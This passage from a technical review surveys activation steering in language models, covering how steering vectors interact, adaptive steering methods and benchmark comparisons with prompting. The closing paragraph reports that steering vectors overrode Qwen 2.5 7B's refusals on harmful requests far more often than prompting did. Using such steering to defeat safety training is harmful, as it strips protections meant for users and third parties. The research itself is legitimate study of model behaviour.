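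A similarity of 0.75 is realistic for closely related concepts. Cowley and colleagues made vectors for six roles in each of five professions, such as the doctor, patient and clinic in medicine and the lawyer, client and law firm in law. Vectors from different professions had average similarities of 0.70 to 0.78. Most of each vector must represent something they all share, perhaps that the text is about professional services. Subtracting the lawyer vector from the doctor vector removes the shared part, but the result pushes the model away from law as well as towards medicine.

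Only two of the ten pairs of professions had arrangements that agreed better than chance. Cowley and colleagues suspect that other relations between the professions obscure the analogy between their roles, since subtraction doesn't remove all the unrelated structure.

Removing the overlap doesn't make two vectors independent, because the model's later layers can still combine them. To second order, adding λv and μw together changes a score by the sum of their separate effects plus

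λμ vᵀHw

where H is again the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose that v alone raises the score for politeness by 1 and that w, a vector for brevity, doesn't affect it. If vᵀHw is −0.6, adding both at a strength of 1 raises politeness by only 0.4, even if v and w are orthogonal. This interaction term depends on the prompt, as the gradient does, so two vectors may combine well on one prompt and interfere on another.

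### Several style traits at once

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) reports that merging vectors for several behaviours into one largely failed, but that adding separate vectors at different places in the model was promising.

Melanie Subbiah, Zara Hall and Kathleen McKeown ran a more detailed comparison in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They made difference-in-means vectors for 36 writing traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and tuned the layer and strength for each trait using short general questions.

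Some traits were hard to produce even on those questions. Bullet points, all-caps emphasis and formal or informal tone were among the ten most effective traits in both models, whereas rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the ten least effective. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that traits work better when they affect the whole text evenly. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, but steering adds the same vector at every token.

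They then applied the vectors to writing summaries and emails, and the ranking of the traits changed. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred badly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. More traits weakened in summaries than in emails, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. A different judge model with a different scale scored the new tasks, so a trait could have appeared to weaken because the second judge was stricter about it. But general strictness wouldn't easily explain why some traits weakened while others grew stronger.

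To isolate the effect of combining vectors, Subbiah and colleagues went back to the short questions and added two vectors at once. They tried four methods:

- Orthogonalised: remove the second vector's component along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- Different layers: add each vector at its own layer.
- Tuned mean: average the two vectors after multiplying each by its tuned strength.
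- Unit norm: scale both vectors to length 1, average them, and multiply by a fixed strength.

The table shows how many points the average trait score fell compared with steering for one trait, and how coherent the text was. Both scales run from 0 to 100, and Subbiah and colleagues count a coherence score below 75 as somewhat incoherent.

| Method | Qwen, trait loss | Qwen, coherence | Llama, trait loss | Llama, coherence |
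|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points. Making the vectors orthogonal didn't solve the problem, so their overlap can't be the only cause. But the comparison understates the differences between the first three methods, because all three did the same thing whenever the two traits had different best layers. Using different layers, which had looked promising in 2024, gave some of the least coherent text. Only the unit-norm method kept the average coherence above 75, but with that method one trait often dominated the other.

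Adding more vectors weakened the traits further. Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four complementary traits in the summaries and emails. With four traits, most methods had an average trait score of zero or below, on a scale from −2 to 2. Under the unit-norm method, the text became more coherent as they added traits.

Averaging explains much of this last result. Subbiah and colleagues fixed the strength at twice L, the typical length of a steering vector at that layer. If the vectors are orthogonal, each of two traits then gets a length of L, the same as adding its vector at a strength of about 1, the lowest value in their initial search. With four traits, each gets only L/2, and the length of the whole addition falls from 1.4L to L. The text becomes more coherent because the model is steered less. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength as the number of traits grows, but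 they didn't test this. Keeping every trait at L would require a strength proportional to the number of traits, and with four orthogonal vectors the addition would be twice as long as with one.

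## Vectors that adapt to the prompt

A fixed steering vector uses the same direction, strength and layer for every prompt. Newer methods let one of these vary with the prompt. If that helps on prompts where the fixed vector failed, the improvement is some evidence of what was wrong there, although gains from an adaptive strength are easy to misinterpret.

To first order, a vector changes a prompt's score by λ g(x) · v, where g(x) is the gradient. Suppose someone wants to raise the score by 1.2 on three prompts:

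| Prompt | g(x) · v | Effect at a strength of 2 | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +1.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 12 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −6 |

Prompts 1 and 2 need different strengths of the same vector. Prompt 3 is anti-steerable, but a method that can use negative strengths will also raise that prompt's score by subtracting the vector. Such a method can succeed on all three prompts even though the direction isn't general, because a general direction would have to work on every prompt with a positive strength.

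### A strength for each activation

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compute the strength from the activation itself. Their method, CLAS, steers every token at every layer:

h' = h + (c · [h, 1]) d

Here d is the steering vector scaled to length 1, [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 added at the end, and c is a list of learned weights. With d = (1, 0) and c = (−1, 0, 3), the strength is 3 minus the activation's first entry. The strength is 2 for the activation (1, 5) and −1 for (4, 5), so both end up with a first entry of 3. If every entry of c except the last is zero, the strength is the same for all activations.

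For each of 11 tasks, Hsu and colleagues used 50 to 200 labelled prompts to make d and only ten prompts, with the wanted completions, to train c. The baseline used the same d with one strength for all layers, chosen by trying a range of values. They tested both methods on 50 new prompts per task. The table shows average accuracy in percent for difference-in-means vectors and random directions.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
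|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, fixed strength | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 46.8 |
| Difference in means, CLAS | 82.2 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 58.6 |
| Random direction, fixed strength | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| Random direction, CLAS | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

The last two rows cast doubt on the explanation suggested by the first two, that the direction was good but its strength was wrong. With CLAS, a random direction unrelated to the task did about as well as the real vector at a fixed strength in two of the four models. CLAS can do this because it trains c to control when the direction is added and when it is subtracted. In Llama 3.1 8B, c has 4,097 entries at each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 trained numbers, so c can hold much of the information about the task instead of d. The real vector still beat the random one in every model, so the direction does contribute.

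Hsu and colleagues also tested an earlier method, DSAS, which multiplies a fixed strength by the output of a classifier. That output lies between 0 and 1, so DSAS can weaken the steering but can't reverse it. With difference-in-means vectors, its average accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the fixed-strength baseline's in every model. They attribute this to DSAS sharing one fixed strength across layers and to its classifier learning to detect the concept rather than to steer well. If sharing a strength across layers does limit accuracy, some of CLAS's gain over the baseline may come from setting a different strength at each layer, which the baseline can't do, rather than from adapting to the prompt.

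CLAS helped more on some tasks than others. With vectors from a more elaborate classifier, it barely changed the results for positive film reviews (87.5%, against 86.0% at a fixed strength) and did slightly worse on ornate vocabulary (77.0% against 81.8%). But accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step arithmetic and from 43% to 65% on translation. This fits Subbiah and colleagues' suggestion that steering works better for traits that affect the whole text evenly.

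Some tasks are impossible at a fixed steering strength. In one test, the model had to return a document in three fields: a negative version, a positive version and an exact copy. A fixed strength could only push the whole reply in one direction, but CLAS steered the first two fields in opposite directions and left the copy nearly perfect.

The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, but Hsu and colleagues also tested how a vector for one task affects the other ten, which shows how the learned strength behaves on unfamiliar prompts. When they steered Llama 3.1 70B towards refusing toxic requests, its accuracy on MMLU fell by 88 points with CLAS and by 6 with a fixed strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU accuracy instead rose by 14 points with CLAS and fell by 28 with a fixed strength. A strength trained on ten examples can evidently cause large losses in accuracy on other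 kinds of prompts, and it's hard to predict when.

### Copying what an instruction does

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a written instruction changes a model's activations. They had the model write a reply under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. Then they ran the same reply through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations without it from those with it. The difference at each token is the vector that the instruction in effect added. This vector was long at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas CAA adds the same vector at every token.

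They trained a replacement for the instruction:

h' = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here α is an overall strength, and w, b and z are learned. The strength at a token can't be negative if α is positive, so this tests the dose more cleanly than CLAS does. The best version was trained on up to 1,000 successful replies per trait to reproduce the changes that the instruction makes to the activations.

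The table shows how strongly the replies expressed a trait, scored out of 100 and averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at steering strengths where the steered replies were as coherent as the instructed ones.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, same strength at each token, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
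| Trained vector, strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, same strength at each token, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, strength set per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At one layer, setting the strength separately for each token added 9 to 25 points. Training the vector, rather than computing it as a difference in means, had already added 14 to 29 points, and moving from one layer to all layers at a constant strength added 35 to 41. Once the vectors acted at every layer, setting the strength per token made little difference. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant strength to the appropriate tokens. Strength therefore explains part of the fixed vector's failure on these traits, but how the vector is found and how many layers it acts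 on explain at least as much.

Varying the strength by token mattered more for instructions about format. On these, Gemma-2-9B complied in 11% of replies without steering or an instruction, 13% with a constant trained vector at one layer, 66% when the strength varied by token, and 86% with the written instruction. The comparison puts the constant vector at a disadvantage, because Heyman and Vandeputte left α at 1 rather than tuning it. Still, it makes sense that formatting, like rhyme, needs steering at particular places in the text.

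For several kinds of format instruction, training barely reduced the gap between the learned changes and those the instruction itself produces. Heyman and Vandeputte take this to mean that one direction per layer can't represent what these instructions do, even with the best choice of strength. As with CLAS, the test questions were new but of the same kind as the training questions.

### Multiplying the activation by a matrix

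Written out with c split into its first entries c₁ and its last entry c₀, CLAS becomes

h' = (I + d c₁ᵀ) h + c₀ d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. This is an affine map: it multiplies the activation by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. Ordinary steering is the special case in which the matrix is I.

Shashwat Singh and colleagues studied affine steering in 2024. They showed that adding the difference in means is the smallest affine change that gives activations without a concept the same mean as activations with it. They also derived a map that matches the spread of the two groups as well as their means. Suppose that activations along one axis have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 without the concept, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 with it. The two maps then do this:

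| Activation before | After adding 4 | After h' = 0.5h + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |

The constant addition leaves one activation four standard deviations below the target mean and pushes another four above it. The affine map gives a larger push to activations that start further from the target, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each prompt. However, matching the full spread of activations with 4,096 entries requires estimating about 8.4 million variances and covariances. A few hundred examples aren't enough to do this without further assumptions. The map also makes the same change to two prompts with the same activation at that token, even if later layers would process them differently because of the earlier text.

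A conceptor is another matrix that replaces the added vector. Joris Postmus and Steven Abreu used conceptors for steering in 2024. One computes R, the average of hhᵀ over examples that show the behaviour, and then

C = R (R + α⁻² I)⁻¹

The steered activation is a multiple of Ch. With α = 1, C keeps 90% of the activation along a main axis of R where the examples have a mean square of 9, but only 9% along an axis where their mean square is 0.1. The conceptor therefore keeps the whole region that the examples occupy, whereas a vector picks out a single direction. But if the prompt's activation is zero along one of R's main axes, multiplying by C leaves it at zero, so the result depends heavily on what the prompt already contains.

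*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scales individual entries of the activation. The method compares pairs of good and bad answers, selects the entries that are most consistently higher or lower for the good answer, and multiplies each by 1 + γ. γ is positive for entries that are usually higher for good answers and negative for the others. The size of the push therefore depends on the entry's current value. With a γ of 0.5, an entry of 4 gets a push of 2, while an entry of 1 gets a push of 0.5.

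This rule can push negative entries the wrong way. If an entry is typically −2 for good answers and −3 for bad ones, γ is positive, and multiplying −2 by 1.5 gives −3, the value for a bad answer. Still, Feng and colleagues show that a few entries can matter more than a whole vector. On yes-or-no questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 70.5% correctly without steering and 71.6% when they added a vector to one attention head's whole output. Changing a single entry of that output gave 74.5%, but this was the best of about 32 entries they tried, so luck probably accounts for some of the difference.

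### A different layer for each prompt

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how much the best layer differs between prompts. They used 13 of the multiple-choice datasets from Tan and colleagues' study, with the same two models and slope measure. They tried each layer's CAA vector on every prompt.

The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 6.5 layers away in the 40-layer Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Steering each prompt at its own best layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Tan's group had found that one layer was best on average for many datasets, but that layer can still be wrong for many individual prompts.

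The 55% and 86% are upper limits, because finding the best layer this way requires knowing the target answer. To choose a layer in advance, Gadgil and colleagues turned each prompt into a list of numbers with an OpenAI text-embedding model and trained a small network to predict the best layer from those numbers. They trained it on 40% of each dataset, or 400 prompts, and labelled each prompt by testing every layer. Choosing one fixed layer requires similar testing, so their method adds little computation.

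The predicted layers raised steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, roughly a third and a seventh of the ceiling, respectively. The network's accuracy was only moderate, which Gadgil and colleagues attributed to limited training data. The text of a prompt may also contain too little information to predict the layer well.

They also repeated Tan's out-of-distribution tests without retraining the network. Steering at the predicted layer worked better than steering at the fixed layer in all four settings and in both models. But the share of prompts steered in the intended direction rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points, and between 17% and 29% still were not. Using the wrong layer therefore caused some of the failures, but most remain when the layer is predicted this way.

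### A different direction for each prompt

Gadgil and colleagues also tested Learn to Steer, a method from Jayneel Parekh and colleagues in which a small network predicts a separate steering vector for each prompt. This allows a comparison between adapting the layer and adapting the direction on the same data:

| | Llama 2, steerability | Llama 2, prompts with a positive slope | Qwen 1.5, steerability | Qwen 1.5, prompts with a positive slope |
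|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, fixed layer | 1.26 | 75% | 1.49 | 83% |
| CAA, predicted layer | 1.50 | 85% | 1.68 | 85% |
| Predicted vector, fixed layer | 2.10 | 90% | 1.89 | 88% |
| Predicted vector and layer | 2.36 | 92% | 2.07 | 92% |

Adapting the direction to the prompt helped more than adapting the layer in both models. Adapting both helped more than either alone, but by less than the sum of the two gains. About 8% of the prompts still had no positive slope when both the direction and the layer were adapted.

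The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the benefit of the predicted vectors. CAA averages activation differences, which mostly cancels the answer letters, but the network learns from single differences. If the network can predict from the question which option shows the behaviour, it could add that option's letter back into the vector, which would raise the multiple-choice score without affecting free text. The results on longer answers are consistent with this. At a fixed layer, predicted vectors raised the share of prompts with a positive slope by 2 to 5 points in three of four tests on truthfulness and safety, and lowered it by 4 points in the other.

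Letter effects can't explain the results of Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, because their main test used free-form answers. IDEEA builds several directions for one concept and picks one for each activation:

1. Record the outputs of the attention heads on examples with and without the concept, and keep the heads whose outputs best separate the two groups.
2. For each of these heads, sort the positive examples into two to six clusters, and the negative examples into the same number.
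3. Pair each negative cluster with one positive cluster, so that the steps between paired clusters point in directions as similar as possible.
4. At each new token, choose one of these steps and add it.

One version chooses the step with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, so that the activation's direction changes as little as possible. The other uses the nearest cluster's step. Both need labelled examples but not gradient descent, though someone has to choose the number of clusters, the number of heads and the steering strength.

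The main test was TruthfulQA, scored as the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones. The natural baseline is ITI (inference-time intervention), which steers attention heads chosen the same way but uses one direction per head. SEA instead multiplies activations by a fixed matrix.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
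| No steering | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| CAA | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| ITI | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| SEA | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| IDEEA, least change in direction | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

This version of IDEEA averages 0.75, compared with 0.66 for ITI. It beat ITI in four of the six models and lost slightly in the other two, where the nearest-cluster version did best. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 34% over no steering, but half of that comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from a very low start.

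Most of the improvement in Llama 2 7B came from fewer refusals. With IDEEA, the share of informative answers rose from 0.63 to 0.85, while the share of truthful answers went from 0.94 to 0.93. The judge counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a single direction towards truth can steer the model towards refusal. Wang and colleagues argue that truthful answers form several groups, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that using separate directions can avoid refusals.

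More freedom in choosing the direction made the results worse. When they dropped the fixed pairing and combined each activation's nearest positive cluster with its nearest negative one, the score fell in all six models, by 0.033 on average compared with the nearest-cluster version. It fell by a further 0.041 when the number of clusters could also differ between the two groups. The directions that worked best stayed close to one another, so this is evidence for moderate variation around a common direction more than for unrelated directions in different contexts.

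In an out-of-distribution test on Llama 3 8B, the steering directions came from ordinary pairs of safe and unsafe replies, while the test prompts were designed to provoke toxic text. The model replied safely 74% of the time without steering, 77% with CAA, 79% with ITI and 85% with the nearest-cluster version of IDEEA. A fixed direction from a sparse autoencoder reached 92%, so a single well-chosen vector could do better than an adaptive one.

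*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small changes to the four matrices in each attention layer instead of adding a vector. The changes are the same for every prompt, but they act on the prompt's activations and alter how much each token attends to the others, so their effect on the residual stream differs between contexts. One round of training, on pairs of better and worse replies pooled over many concepts, has to work for all later concepts.

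Jafari and colleagues then compared MetaSteer's effect with the CAA vector for the 150 concepts that Fan and colleagues had used. For each concept they averaged the shift in activations over prompts and computed

s = cos(v_CAA, mean shift)

Averaged over six models, the similarity was higher for concepts that change a whole reply, such as language or output format, than for concepts like the framing of an argument, which need different changes in different places. Yet adaptive strengths helped a lot on translation and format instructions. Both results can be true because the similarity compares only directions and doesn't show how much of the vector each token needs.

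The similarity is also a weak test of whether the direction varies between prompts, because the mean shift can match the CAA vector even if the shifts on single prompts point well away from it. A low similarity doesn't show that the direction varies, since Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that another fixed direction might match the shifts well.

### How adaptive steering compares with prompting

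A written instruction adapts to context without extra machinery, because the model's attention to it varies from token to token. In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods with instructions on hundreds of concepts. A judge model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept, for fluency and for relevance to the user's request. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. Prompting scored higher than every representation method tested.

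Heyman and Vandeputte ran their methods on the same two sets of 500 concepts and list the original scores beside their own:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, 2025 | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means, 2025 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Written instruction, 2025 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained vector, same strength at each token, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Trained vector, strength set per token, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
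| Trained vectors, same strength at each token, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors, strength set per token, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The best method scored higher than prompting on both models. HyperSteer (2025), which uses a second network to produce the intervention from the prompt and a description of the concept, had already beaten prompting by a smaller margin (0.742 and 1.091). The ordinary difference-in-means vector still scores far lower. As with the personality traits, most of the gain came from training the vectors and applying them at all layers, and only a little came from varying the strength.

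The comparison isn't quite even. The vectors were trained on 72 example replies per concept from a stronger model, whereas *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that steering prompts averaged 93 tokens in its own version of the test. That paper got 1.079 for prompting on Gemma-2-9B, so the baseline is reproducible, but a lead of 0.045 over it is small. On Gemma-2-2B, the best method's replies were noticeably less relevant to the user's request than those produced by prompting.

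MetaSteer appears to have a bigger lead. Jafari and colleagues report AxBench scores of 1.51 to 1.62 on six models, against 0.97 to 1.53 for prompting. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, because each one equals the harmonic mean of the three average ratings, while AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply and then averages the results. If two replies were rated (2, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 2), AxBench's method would give 1 and the other would give 1.5. MetaSteer's lead over prompting could still be real, since both were scored the same way. But MetaSteer uses one set of trained changes for all concepts, so the model has to get the concept from its input. The method is therefore better described as training a model to follow requests for a concept than as a substitute for those requests.

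The low scores for sparse autoencoders are also in dispute. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its subtitle that they can outperform simple baselines. However, its comparison gives steering some advantage. It picks the best of 20 strengths for each feature, using the same overall rating that it uses to evaluate steering. Prompting has no such setting, so its score is the average over the test instructions.

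Results outside AxBench are mixed. In Hsu and colleagues' tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, a prompt that described the task averaged 89% on the nine tasks unrelated to refusal, and CLAS averaged 85%. Wang and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B towards four social traits in a game about dividing money and measured how closely its choices matched each trait. The nearest-cluster version of IDEEA averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for a system prompt that only named the persona and 0.73 for one that explained how the persona decides. Wang and colleagues treat the last prompt as an artificial upper bound because it reveals the criteria, but anyone who wants the behaviour can use such a prompt.

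Combining steering with a written instruction often works better than using either alone. On the format instructions, adding Heyman and Vandeputte's single-layer method to the written instruction raised compliance from 86% to 93% in Gemma-2-9B and from 62% to 86% in Mistral 7B, though coherence in Mistral fell from 82 to 76 out of 100.

Steering most clearly outperforms prompting when the model has been trained to resist the instruction. When Hsu and colleagues tried to make Qwen 2.5 7B comply with harmful requests, a task prompt succeeded 13% of the time, a vector at a fixed strength succeeded 76% of the time, and CLAS succeeded 88% of the time.
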